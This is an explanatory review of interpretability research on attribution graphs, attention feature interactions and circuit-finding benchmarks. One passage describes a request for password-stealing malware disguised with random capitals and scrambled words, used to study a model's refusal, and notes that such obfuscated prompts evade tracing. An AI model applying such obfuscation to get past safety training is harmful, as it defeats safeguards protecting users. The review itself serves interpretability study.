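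Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs better. Per-layer transcoders got broadly similar results, but their error was smaller after one layer and then grew slightly faster. Better reconstruction, or a design that shows more of the intermediate steps, doesn't necessarily make a graph match the original model more closely.

The case studies may have worked as well as they did because their tests were much easier to pass. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, checked only whether other groups and the output moved in the expected direction, and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation very coarse. They write that a graph would ideally let them predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature.

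### Goodfire's test on a known mechanism

If researchers already know how a model does something, they can check whether an attribution graph leads them to the same answer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found neurons that suppress years earlier than the starting year and promote later ones. The cut-off changes with the prompt, from around 11 for a war that began in 1711 to around 60 for one that began in 1760.

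Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features. When it replaced the model's MLPs, token accuracy was 59%, which Goodfire considers consistent with the earlier results. The researchers then made a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and picked out the features with the largest effects on the ten most likely answers. To find out what these features did in general, they ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years and calculated how much each feature directly promoted every possible answer.

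The graph did lead to relevant features. The feature with the largest effect on the answer "18" was in layer 8 and was most active in text full of dates, at the point where a larger year appeared. It promoted years after 12 and suppressed earlier ones, which is right for a war that began in 1711. But it promoted much the same years whatever the starting year was, so it would still promote 62 for a war that began in 1790.

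Another feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. It promoted answers from about 10 to 30 and suppressed larger ones. Goodfire suggests there may be many similar features for other ranges. If so, the transcoder could compute the right function differently from the original model, by combining many narrow features to produce the moving cut-off that single neurons produce in the original.

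Goodfire doesn't know why the features that seemed most relevant depended so little on the starting year. One possible reason it gives is that the calculation measures each feature separately, while in the model they all act together. The choice of prompt probably matters too. On a single prompt about 1711, a feature for "later than the starting year" and one for "larger than about 12" have nearly the same effect, so the graph can't distinguish them. Goodfire noticed the difference only because it varied the year. The 2023 study used many prompts from the start to choose its neurons.

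### Interventions in an image generator

Researchers outside Anthropic have also tested whether graphs help researchers choose what to change in a model. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) adapted the method to FLUX.1 [schnell], a model that turns random noise into an image in four steps, guided by a text prompt. Each of their graphs traces the activation of one feature, such as a feature for red areas of the image. They then changed features in the model and judged the resulting images. For ten experiments, people labelled the results without knowing which intervention had produced them.

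One experiment dealt with objects that the model draws in their usual colour even when the prompt asks for another, such as a white stop sign. The graph for the red feature showed that features active on the words "stop sign" were pushing it up, against the features for "white". Suppressing the red feature alone often wasn't enough, so Mazur and colleagues suppressed three of these other sources as well. To check that the graph had helped, and that they weren't succeeding just by suppressing more features, they compared it with three other ways of choosing three companions for the red feature. Each row covers eight prompts with 30 images each:

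| How they chose the three companions | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| red feature only, no companions | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
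| from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph gave the highest success rate, but its lead of 5.4 percentage points over features that are often active together with the red feature was not statistically significant. It also destroyed the object less often than that method, by 7.9 points, but only one person labelled the images. When an AI model judged the same images, this gap shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer significant. The graph's advantage was larger in two other image generators, again with an AI judge. Among images that had shown the usual colour, it corrected 81.9% compared with 62.7% in one model, and 65.7% compared with 41.4% in the other.

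A graph also contains negative edges, which a ranking by activation can't show. In the graph for a cat feature, Mazur and colleagues found a feature that is active on the word "dog" and suppresses cat features. They ran three interventions on 36 images from dog prompts. Inverting this feature alone never produced a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one cat. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of images, even though the dog features were suppressed less strongly. Because of that difference, the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the results fit the claim that the model has to both remove the dog and stop suppressing the cat.

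In another experiment, the graph for a feature that responds to reflections had one dominant source in the layer before. Suppressing that source often removed or weakened reflections. Two other features in the same layer served as controls. Their direct effects in the graph were only about 1% as large, and suppressing them with the same strength left all 85 images unchanged.

Not every intervention worked as hoped. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", Mazur and colleagues amplified features for emptiness in the part of the model that processes the text. The cat was absent from 12.5% of images, compared with 8.75% without the intervention. The text features seemed to represent the request correctly but had little effect on the picture.

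The images are a good test in one respect, because constrained patching can't guarantee the results. The original model produces the images after many more layers that the graphs don't cover. But the interventions were extreme. The colour experiment multiplied each feature's activation by −80. A graph describes small departures from one run of the model much better than changes of this size, so success here is stronger evidence that the graph found important features than that its edge weights are accurate.

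### How many prompts yield an explanation

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. Their published cases are successes, which they describe as a biased sample shaped by the limits of the tools. Even in those cases, they say, the mechanisms they report account for only a small fraction of what the model does.

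The figure is a more candid estimate than most in the field, but it doesn't measure how often the graphs are accurate. The replacement model may reach the answer by a neat route that the original doesn't use, which makes the graph satisfying but wrong. An accurate graph may also be unsatisfying because the original computation is too tangled for a person to follow. Other researchers can't reproduce the estimate without knowing which prompts the team tried and what counted as insight. The rate could well be lower for prompts that weren't chosen with the method in mind.

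How much a low rate matters depends on the purpose. One well-tested poem is enough to show that a language model can plan a rhyme, and failures on other poems don't weaken that evidence. But someone who has to explain a particular prediction, such as a harmful answer, can't choose an easier prompt. At the reported rate, they would get no satisfying graph about three times out of four, and even with one, they would still need interventions on the original model to check it.

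## What does an attribution graph leave out?

An attribution graph can omit the step a reader wants explained even if every edge in it is correct. It holds attention weights fixed, it can't trace whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and it has nodes only for features that are active on the prompt being analyzed. The features are also often narrower than the concepts people use to describe a computation.

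### Why a head attended where it did

The edges of an attribution graph include the information that attention heads moved between positions, but the graph doesn't explain why the heads attended to those positions. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which this omission matters little. On many other prompts, they say, it made their graphs essentially useless.

One of these prompts is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to "say Sally" features and the "Sally" logit at the end of the prompt. So the model wrote "Sally" because the name had appeared earlier. But "visiting" and "sad" had appeared earlier too, and the graph doesn't show why the model copied the name instead of one of those words.

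Researchers already knew much of the answer from far smaller models. An induction head attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It depends on another head in an earlier layer, which records at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head can then use that record to find "Sally" and copy it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could be seen as a step backwards here, since older methods had uncovered this mechanism.

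The second example is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B", and the graph traces this mainly to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three features that seem to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions confirmed that these were crucial, but the researchers could only guess how the attention heads used them.

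### Crediting an attention score to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of what was missing. Before softmax, a head gives every pair of positions a score. If x is the residual stream at the query position (the one that attends), y is the stream at the key position, and W is the head's query and key matrices multiplied together, then

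score = xᵀWy

Sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream can write each side as a sum of features, a constant b and an error ε:

x = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + b + εₓ

y = Σⱼ cⱼvⱼ + b + ε_y

Here a and c are the features' activations at the two positions, and each v is a feature's direction. Multiplying out gives

score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢcⱼ(vᵢᵀWvⱼ) + terms that contain b or ε

The attention score is exactly the sum of one term for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature. Researchers can sort these terms by size and read the labels of the features in the largest pairs.

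Kamath and colleagues give an example in which the aunt's name is Mary Sue and the model has to write "Sue" after "Aunt Mary". With invented numbers for the activations (in brackets) and the weights, the two main types of interaction might look like this:

| | Key: "token after 'Mary'" (3) | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 0 |
| Query: "name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

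The two interactions together contribute 5 to the score. The other two combinations contribute little or nothing, so the two interactions are independent, and the heads respond to two separate reasons for attending to "Sue".

An explanation of a head's attention is useful only if that head mattered to the prediction. Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate each head's share of an edge, which they call its head loading. For a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer, head h contributes

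aₛaₜ(vₜᵀOₕVₕvₛ) · attentionₕ

where Vₕ and Oₕ are the matrices that the head uses to read information and write it back, and attentionₕ is the weight between the two positions.

This calculation is impractical in an ordinary attribution graph, where an edge can span many layers and follow many routes, each through a different sequence of heads. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, five layers allow 13⁵, or about 371,000, routes. Placing autoencoder features at every layer limits each edge to one layer of heads. But edges must then cross the original MLPs, which are nonlinear, so they lose the exactness that transcoders provided. Kamath and colleagues had tried two alternatives that avoid this problem, but reconstruction errors built up across layers and error nodes dominated the results.

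### What the pairs revealed

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" to the end of the text attended to it both because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, and suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in those heads' keys only. The information available for copying stayed the same, so the intervention could change only where the heads attended. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

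They suspect they had to alter so many heads because later heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough.

They also traced how "Sally" came to carry the information that it was an aunt's name. Query-side features for first names interacted with key-side features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." This analysis ignored position, which presumably matters when a text has several titles and each name has to be matched with the right one.

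In the multiple-choice example, the important heads tended to attend to correct answers on any prompt, because the constant term on the query side interacted with the "correct answer" features. They attended more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and activating them on A or C, and they report that the model's answers supported it. But they couldn't fully explain why the features were active on 1945, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

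The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features behind the answer got much of their input from "banana", and no difference in the source features explained the opposite answers. Different attention heads carried the edges in the two graphs, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and activating a "red" one on the query side of these heads was enough to change "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. There was no clear evidence in either case that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one in the question.

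### What remains unexplained about attention

These feature pairs explain a score, but the model uses the weights that softmax computes from all the scores together. If two positions have scores of 5 and 3, the first gets 88% of their combined weight. A feature pair that adds 2 to both scores leaves this split unchanged, even if it is the largest in the list. To explain why a head attends to one position, researchers also have to check what lowered the scores of the others, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important cases.

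The number of feature pairs also makes them difficult to rank. With 200 active features at each of two positions, every head has 40,000 pairs. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead look for a small number of interpretable directions shared by a head's queries and keys. A head's attention score is high when features on the query and key sides line up in these directions.

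The OpenMOSS version of the graphs on Neuronpedia has nodes for attention as well as for MLP features. It replaces attention layers with sparse units called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). A user who selects a unit can see which features contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs. This version was available for Qwen3-1.7B, a fairly small model.

Labels for attention heads have the same weakness as labels for features. Kamath and colleagues themselves caution that a head that attends to correct answers on one prompt may do something else on most text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for checking what a head does across a wide range of text.

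### Activity that the features don't reconstruct

A transcoder's error depends on the MLP's input, so in the original model it has causes in earlier layers and tokens. The graph treats the error as a constant, so tracing stops at an error node. If a feature gets 6 of its 8 units of input from an error node, we can trace only the other 2 further back.

The average errors mentioned earlier, about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, come from text similar to what the transcoders were trained on. Errors can be much larger on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, disguised with random capitals and scrambled words. Haiku refused, and the graph showed refusal features active where the reply begins. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the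 refusal. This seriously limits the method for studying attempts to get around a model's safety training, since such prompts are often deliberately unlike ordinary text.

Part of the problem is that a transcoder has too few features for everything the model may have learned. In the 18-layer model, the reconstruction error fell as Ameisen and colleagues added features, while the number active per token stayed about the same.

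Another option is to build the graph from the model's own neurons, which need no reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons harder to interpret than features and less efficient at reproducing MLP outputs. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. Marks and colleagues had needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of a model's behaviour on grammar tasks, although explaining a behaviour is a different standard from controlling it.

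*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach with the backward-pass rules of RelP, which replaces gradients with steadier coefficients. ADAG leaves the forward pass intact, so there are no error nodes. But it still treats attention weights as fixed, and someone still has to work out what each neuron does.

### Features that matter because they are inactive

Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that support declining a question. When the model recognises the person in the question, features for known entities suppress these features, and the model answers. If they are suppressed by mistake, the model may invent an answer. To explain that answer, we need to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph leaves out inactive features by default.

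An attribution graph leaves out inactive features, along with the inhibition that kept them inactive. Suppose a "can't answer" feature gets +6 from features for questions about a person and −10 from known-entity features. Its pre-activation is −4, so its activation is 0, and so is the weight of every outgoing edge. The feature has no influence on the output by the graph's measure, so it would be pruned even if it had a node. Yet without the −10, its activation would be 6, which might change the answer.

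If researchers already suspect that an inactive feature matters, they can add it to the graph. Its incoming edges are still well defined because they add up to its pre-activation, so the graph then shows the −10. Choosing which features to add is difficult because tens of millions are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and the invented "Michael Batkin", and looking at features active on at least one prompt of each pair. This works when researchers can think of a suitable comparison, but it makes the method less able to reveal mechanisms nobody had suspected. They suggest switching off active features and recording which inactive ones come on as a possible alternative.

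Attribution patching compares two prompts, so it can score a feature that is inactive on the original one. With the Jordan question as the original prompt and the Batkin question as the contrast, the "can't answer" feature rises from 0 to 6. If each unit of the feature would lower the metric by 0.5, its score is 6 × (−0.5) = −3. The gradient of −0.5 exists even though the feature is off on the original prompt, because later layers would respond if it came on.

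The known-entity feature that suppresses the "can't answer" feature is harder to credit. Suppose patching lowers the known-entity feature from 10 to 0, and each unit of it lowers the "can't answer" feature's pre-activation by 1. The patch would raise the "can't answer" feature to 6 and lower the metric by 3. But before the patch, the pre-activation is below zero, where the slope is zero, so the estimated effect through this route is 0. Reversing the patch gives a usable slope, because the "can't answer" feature is active on the Batkin prompt. The estimate is then 10 × 0.5 = 5, which overstates the true effect of 3 but still shows the connection.

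Attribution patching can give a nonzero score to a feature that is inactive on the original prompt only if the feature is active on the contrast prompt. If the replacement value is zero instead of the feature's activation on a contrast prompt, every inactive feature scores zero, so attribution patching misses the same features as the graph.

### No single "say during" feature

Many graphs contain features with labels such as "say X", but a single word can have several such features. Ameisen and colleagues checked twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that no feature was active on all twelve, perhaps because different features cover different contexts for the word.

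This is an example of feature splitting, in which a transcoder spreads what people regard as one concept across several narrower features. The "say during" features became more specific as the transcoder grew, so enlarging it to reduce reconstruction error makes splitting worse. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover. The general feature might then be active on American cities except New York and Los Angeles, and a researcher relying on its label would wrongly conclude that the model had not recognised New York as a city.

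Feature splitting also makes a graph harder to read and prune. A single feature that carries 10% of the influence on a prediction will probably survive pruning. If that influence is split among ten narrow features carrying 1% each, several may be removed, and a reader may not notice that the remaining ones belong together.

Researchers have proposed Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general and specific features together, and ways to combine related features after training. For the original graphs, Ameisen and colleagues grouped features into supernodes by hand, without using either method.

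### The judgement in a supernode

Which features belong together depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. For the Dallas prompt, a researcher might group the features for several neighbouring states but keep Texas separate, since only Texas leads to "Austin". A different grouping would make more sense on another prompt, so the rules are hard to set in advance.

Researchers also choose what to leave out when they simplify a graph into a diagram. Ameisen and colleagues often omitted features they considered necessary but uninteresting, such as those that identify a prompt as a maths problem. They chose not to measure how much of the behaviour the simplified diagrams explain. Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams subjective simplifications and publish the full graphs alongside them.

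Grouping features by hand is slow as well, taking one to two hours per graph according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). Manual grouping also makes mechanisms hard to compare across prompts. The "say during" supernodes from two prompts may share few features, so whether they represent the same mechanism is again a matter of judgement.

### Automatic grouping and labelling

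Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors or by their connections in the graph. Three later groups tried other kinds of evidence.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (2026, first released in 2025), Birardi and Paulo test each feature on four or five new prompts related to the original. On the new prompts, one feature in Gemma-2-2B was most active on "is", "the" or "as" just before "capital", so their program labelled it "Say (capital)". The original Dallas prompt alone might have suggested a feature for the word "is", because the feature was active on the "is" at the end. The program uses fixed rules to assign every feature to one of four types, then groups features with the same type and name into a supernode.

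Arora and colleagues group neurons by two of the quantities from earlier in this account: how much each token of the prompt contributes to a neuron, and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. For each pair of neurons, they measure the similarity of the input contributions and of the output contributions, set negative values to zero, and take the harmonic mean. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 give

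2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.53

If either similarity is zero or negative, the result is zero, so neurons that respond to the same words but push the prediction in opposite directions tend to end up in different groups. On a set of questions about state capitals, with 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within groups had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. But the groups were not well separated. Their silhouette score was only 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a high score means that members are much closer to their own group than to others.

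Patel and colleagues use the simplest method. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model then sorts the descriptions into named groups, starting with the 50 most influential features, and merges or removes groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

All three groups compared their results with human work:

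| Method | Test | Human | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birardi and Paulo | answers changed to "Austin", out of 49 states | 38 | 40 |
| Arora and colleagues | predicting input contributions from a description (correlation) | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Arora and colleagues | predicting output contributions from a description (correlation) | 0.648 | 0.812 |
| Patel and colleagues, top 50 features | picking the group's feature out of ten | 66.6% | 80.8% |
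| Patel and colleagues, top 50 features | picking texts that activate the group | 81.8% | 81.7% |

The first row is the most convincing test of whether the groups matter because it comes from interventions on the model. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one state and activated those for Texas, without freezing attention. Random features never changed the answer to "Austin", and the features with the most influence changed it for at most 6 states. But in the human condition, only the Texas groups came from a person, because no human labels existed for the other 49 states. A swap also counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked. The automatic groups were less reliable in other domains, redirecting 41.7% of answers about company founders and 18.9% of answers about painters.

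On the Dallas graph, the automatic groups also had a higher replacement score than the human ones, 0.53 compared with 0.30. This advantage is less meaningful because the automatic groups contained 458 features and the human groups contained 21.

Arora and colleagues scored descriptions of eight groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. A language model read each description and predicted the group's contributions, and the researchers compared these predictions with the true contributions. The automatic descriptions had an advantage because the program wrote several candidates and kept the one that scored best on this test. Even so, the automatic input descriptions were no better than the human ones. For the neurons labelled "say Austin", the human input description scored 0.665 and the automatic one 0.437.

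Patel and colleagues used 15 human-annotated graphs of Gemma-2-2B. The model-made groups' lead in picking features may come partly from the test, which has a language model match the same feature descriptions that a language model used to form the groups. When the test used texts instead, the two kinds of group did equally well. The version that sorted every feature scored 93.4% at picking features, but the wrong options came from ungrouped features, and this version left fewer relevant features ungrouped.

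Their method was good at finding an intermediate step. On 100 questions like the Dallas one, it produced a group for the right state or country 97 times. In two of the other three cases it missed the relevant features, and in the third the pruned graph had none. But on arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to distinguish the known steps. The method doesn't use a feature's layer, position or connections, all of which a person would normally check.

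These programs make grouping faster and more consistent, but people still make some decisions. Birardi and Paulo refined their thresholds on pilot graphs, Arora and colleagues chose the number of groups by hand, and Patel and colleagues gave the language model detailed instructions about what makes a group useful. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had human experts annotate the circuits of a model that handles images and text, and considered this the most accurate option.

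### Weights that apply to every prompt

A graph covers one prompt, but the transcoder's weights are the same for all prompts. In principle, we could use them to make a single map of how features affect each other. For cross-layer features, Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight from a source s to a target t as

V(s→t) = (Σₗ dₛˡ) · eₜ

with d and e for decoder and encoder vectors, as in the formula for an edge. V is the part of an edge's strength that comes from the residual stream alone, before multiplying by the source's activation.

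Interference makes most of these weights hard to interpret. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so almost every pair overlaps to some degree. Two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.03, but among 30 million random directions, the closest match to any one of them would reach about 0.17 by chance. An overlap has no effect if the two features are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

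One remedy is to consider how often features are active together. With i as the source, j as the target, and E for an average over a large body of text, they calculate

TWERA = V(i→j) · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the target is strongly active. Here are four invented cases:

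| Source feature | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| never active with the target | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| often active with the target | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| barely connected, but strongly active with the target | 0.1 | 20 | 2 |
| always switches the target off | −8 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows show the intended effect, and many more of the game feature's main connections made sense with this measure. The third row shows that TWERA can promote a tiny weight only because two features occur together, which Ameisen and colleagues also observed. The last row shows the problem of inactive features again. If a source always prevents the target from activating, the two never occur together, so TWERA discards a real connection as if it were interference.

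Limiting the map to one kind of task works better. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of their 10,000 addition problems, most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 get input from the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Outside arithmetic, Lindsey and colleagues found that a general feature for harmful requests gets input from features for many specific kinds of harm. A graph for a single prompt would show only the kinds of harm in that prompt.

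Virtual weights also leave out connections that pass through attention. Researchers could calculate a separate weight for each head, but information can pass through several heads in succession, and a connection through a head matters only when the head attends to the right position. A map of these connections would also need to explain when each head attends to which positions.

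## Do different prompts and methods find the same circuit?

Different prompts for the same task usually produce similar circuits when the circuits are made of whole attention heads and MLPs, but very different ones when they are made of neurons or features. Changing the method can alter a circuit more than changing the task does. Two circuits that share almost no edges can also reproduce the model's answers equally often, so a high match rate doesn't show that a circuit is unique.

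### How the replacement changes the score

Researchers score a circuit by leaving its edges alone, replacing the values on all other edges, and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. They usually measure this with the faithfulness formula from the work on sparse feature circuits, which gives 0 when no edges are kept and 1 when the circuit matches the whole model.

The result depends on the replacement values. Suppose the metric is M = a + b and the proposed circuit contains only a. Component a is 3 on the original prompt, −3 on the contrast prompt and 0 on average over a set of reference prompts. Component b is 2 on both prompts and 1 on average.

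| Replacement | Whole model | Nothing kept | Circuit kept | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contrast prompt | 5 | −1 | 5 | 1.00 |
| average | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 |
| zero | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0.60 |

The model and the circuit are the same in every row. Using contrast values tests only what differs between the two prompts, and *a* accounts for all of that difference. Using zeros also tests for the constant contribution from *b*, which the circuit leaves out.

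Miller, Chughtai and Saunders made this problem widely known with *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). Mueller, Geiger and colleagues cite it in *MIB* (2025) for the point that the contrast prompt largely defines the task. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark therefore fixes the contrast for every prompt, so that it tests all methods on the same task.

### The benchmark

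The benchmark's circuit track uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are the name task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and easy and hard sets of school science questions. Each method ranks the model's edges or nodes, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits that keep from 0.1% to 100% of the edges.

Mueller and colleagues use two scores because researchers want circuits for two purposes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. It is high when the circuit contains the parts that help the model give the right answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. It is low when the circuit behaves like the full model, which requires including the parts that work against the right answer. If faithfulness were 1.2 at every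 size, CPR would be 1.2 and CMD 0.2. If it were 0.8 at every size, CPR would be 0.8 and CMD would still be 0.2.

Here are some of the distances, where lower is better:

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, names | Gemma-2-2B, names | Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | Llama-3.1-8B, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| real patches of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | not run |
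| edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending the prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended prompts, which averages the gradient over mixtures of the two prompts, does best overall. Its lead on CMD is slim, with an average of 0.07 over all 11 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.08 for plain edge attribution patching. On CPR it beats the plain method on all 11, though other methods beat it on some. Ranking whole nodes usually does badly because including a node adds all its outgoing edges to the circuit's size.

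The choice of replacement values also affects the search. On the name task in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching had a distance of 0.03 when it scored edges with contrast values and 0.29 when it used averages. The benchmark tests with contrast values, so a search that uses them has an advantage.

Real patching did much worse than the alternatives on Qwen, although it measures each edge's effect exactly. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for it, since it takes so long. They also patched one edge at a time, whereas the test replaces everything outside the circuit at once. Zhang and Wang point out that patching several components together adds an interaction term for every pair, and a ranking of single effects leaves these out.

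CMD counts circuit size on a linear scale, so circuits with more than half of the edges make up half of the score, and circuits with under 1% of them make up less than a hundredth. A method whose circuits failed completely at every size up to 2% of the edges, and worked perfectly from 5% upwards, would have a CMD of about 0.03. A distance like that is therefore weak evidence about circuits small enough for people to read.

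A high CPR can be misleading too. EAP-IG's CPR for names in Gemma-2-2B was 3.20, so its circuits favored the right name about three times as strongly as the model does. Its CMD of 0.04 must come from different circuits, because a curve that averages 3.2 is on average at least 2.2 away from 1. Both sets of circuits evidently come from the same ranking, and presumably differ in whether edges that lower the score are allowed in.

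Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to do the name task with a circuit they had chosen in advance, so they could check each method's edges against the true ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, EAP-IG with blended activations scored 0.81, plain edge attribution patching 0.73, EAP-IG with blended prompts 0.71 and real patches 0.28. The method that reproduced behaviour best overall was not the best at finding the true edges, though this test used only one artificial model.

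### Later entries

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. One team averaged the scores from plain edge attribution patching, both kinds of EAP-IG and a slower method that learns which edges to prune. This gave a CPR of 2.43 on names in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended prompts. The team's entry covered only GPT-2 small and Qwen.

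Another team noticed that some edges help on some prompts and hurt on others. They resampled the training prompts, dropped edges whose sign wasn't stable across samples, and kept a fixed share of helpful edges in each circuit. Arad and colleagues single out this entry for its low distances. But most of its gains over EAP-IG were 0.01 or less, and on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. A third entry, which scored whole paths instead of edges, had a distance of 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2 small and 0.57 on the same task in Qwen.

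### Drawing the prompts again

A benchmark score describes one circuit from one set of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the circuit changes when the prompts do. They first measured the effects of edges in GPT-2 small by actually patching them, one prompt at a time. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so an edge that averages 0.2 could score 0.5 on one prompt and −0.1 on another.

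Averaging over many prompts smooths out this variation for the strongest edges, but edges near the cut-off for inclusion still enter or leave the circuit depending on which prompts are in the sample.

To compare two circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 15 have an index of 15/25 = 0.6. They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B:

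| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Prompts where the circuit's answer differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| the same prompts, resampled with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| new prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| the same prompts, reworded | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues take the higher figures as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual edges. That reading is doubtful, because resampling is a standard way to imitate drawing new prompts, so the first two rows should have been close. The last row also covers only two of the three tasks. Méloux and colleagues suggest 0.8 under resampling as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable, and the average here is well below that.

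### Changing the settings

Settings that a paper might mention only in passing had larger effects. Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of attribution patching on each task in the instruction-tuned Llama. For Greater-Than, one version of EAP-IG summed the scores over prompts and used average activations as replacements, which produced a circuit of 28 edges. Another took the median score and used contrast activations, which produced a circuit of 10 edges. The two circuits shared three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Their answers differed from the model's about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts, so these rates give little basis for choosing between them.

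On the name task, two of the seven circuits had only one edge in common. But each of the seven gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the low overlap is weak evidence about whether circuits that match the model's answers would overlap more.

The circuit found also depends on how strong the contrast is. Méloux and colleagues made contrast prompts for GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the token vectors, and the circuit changed as they increased the noise.

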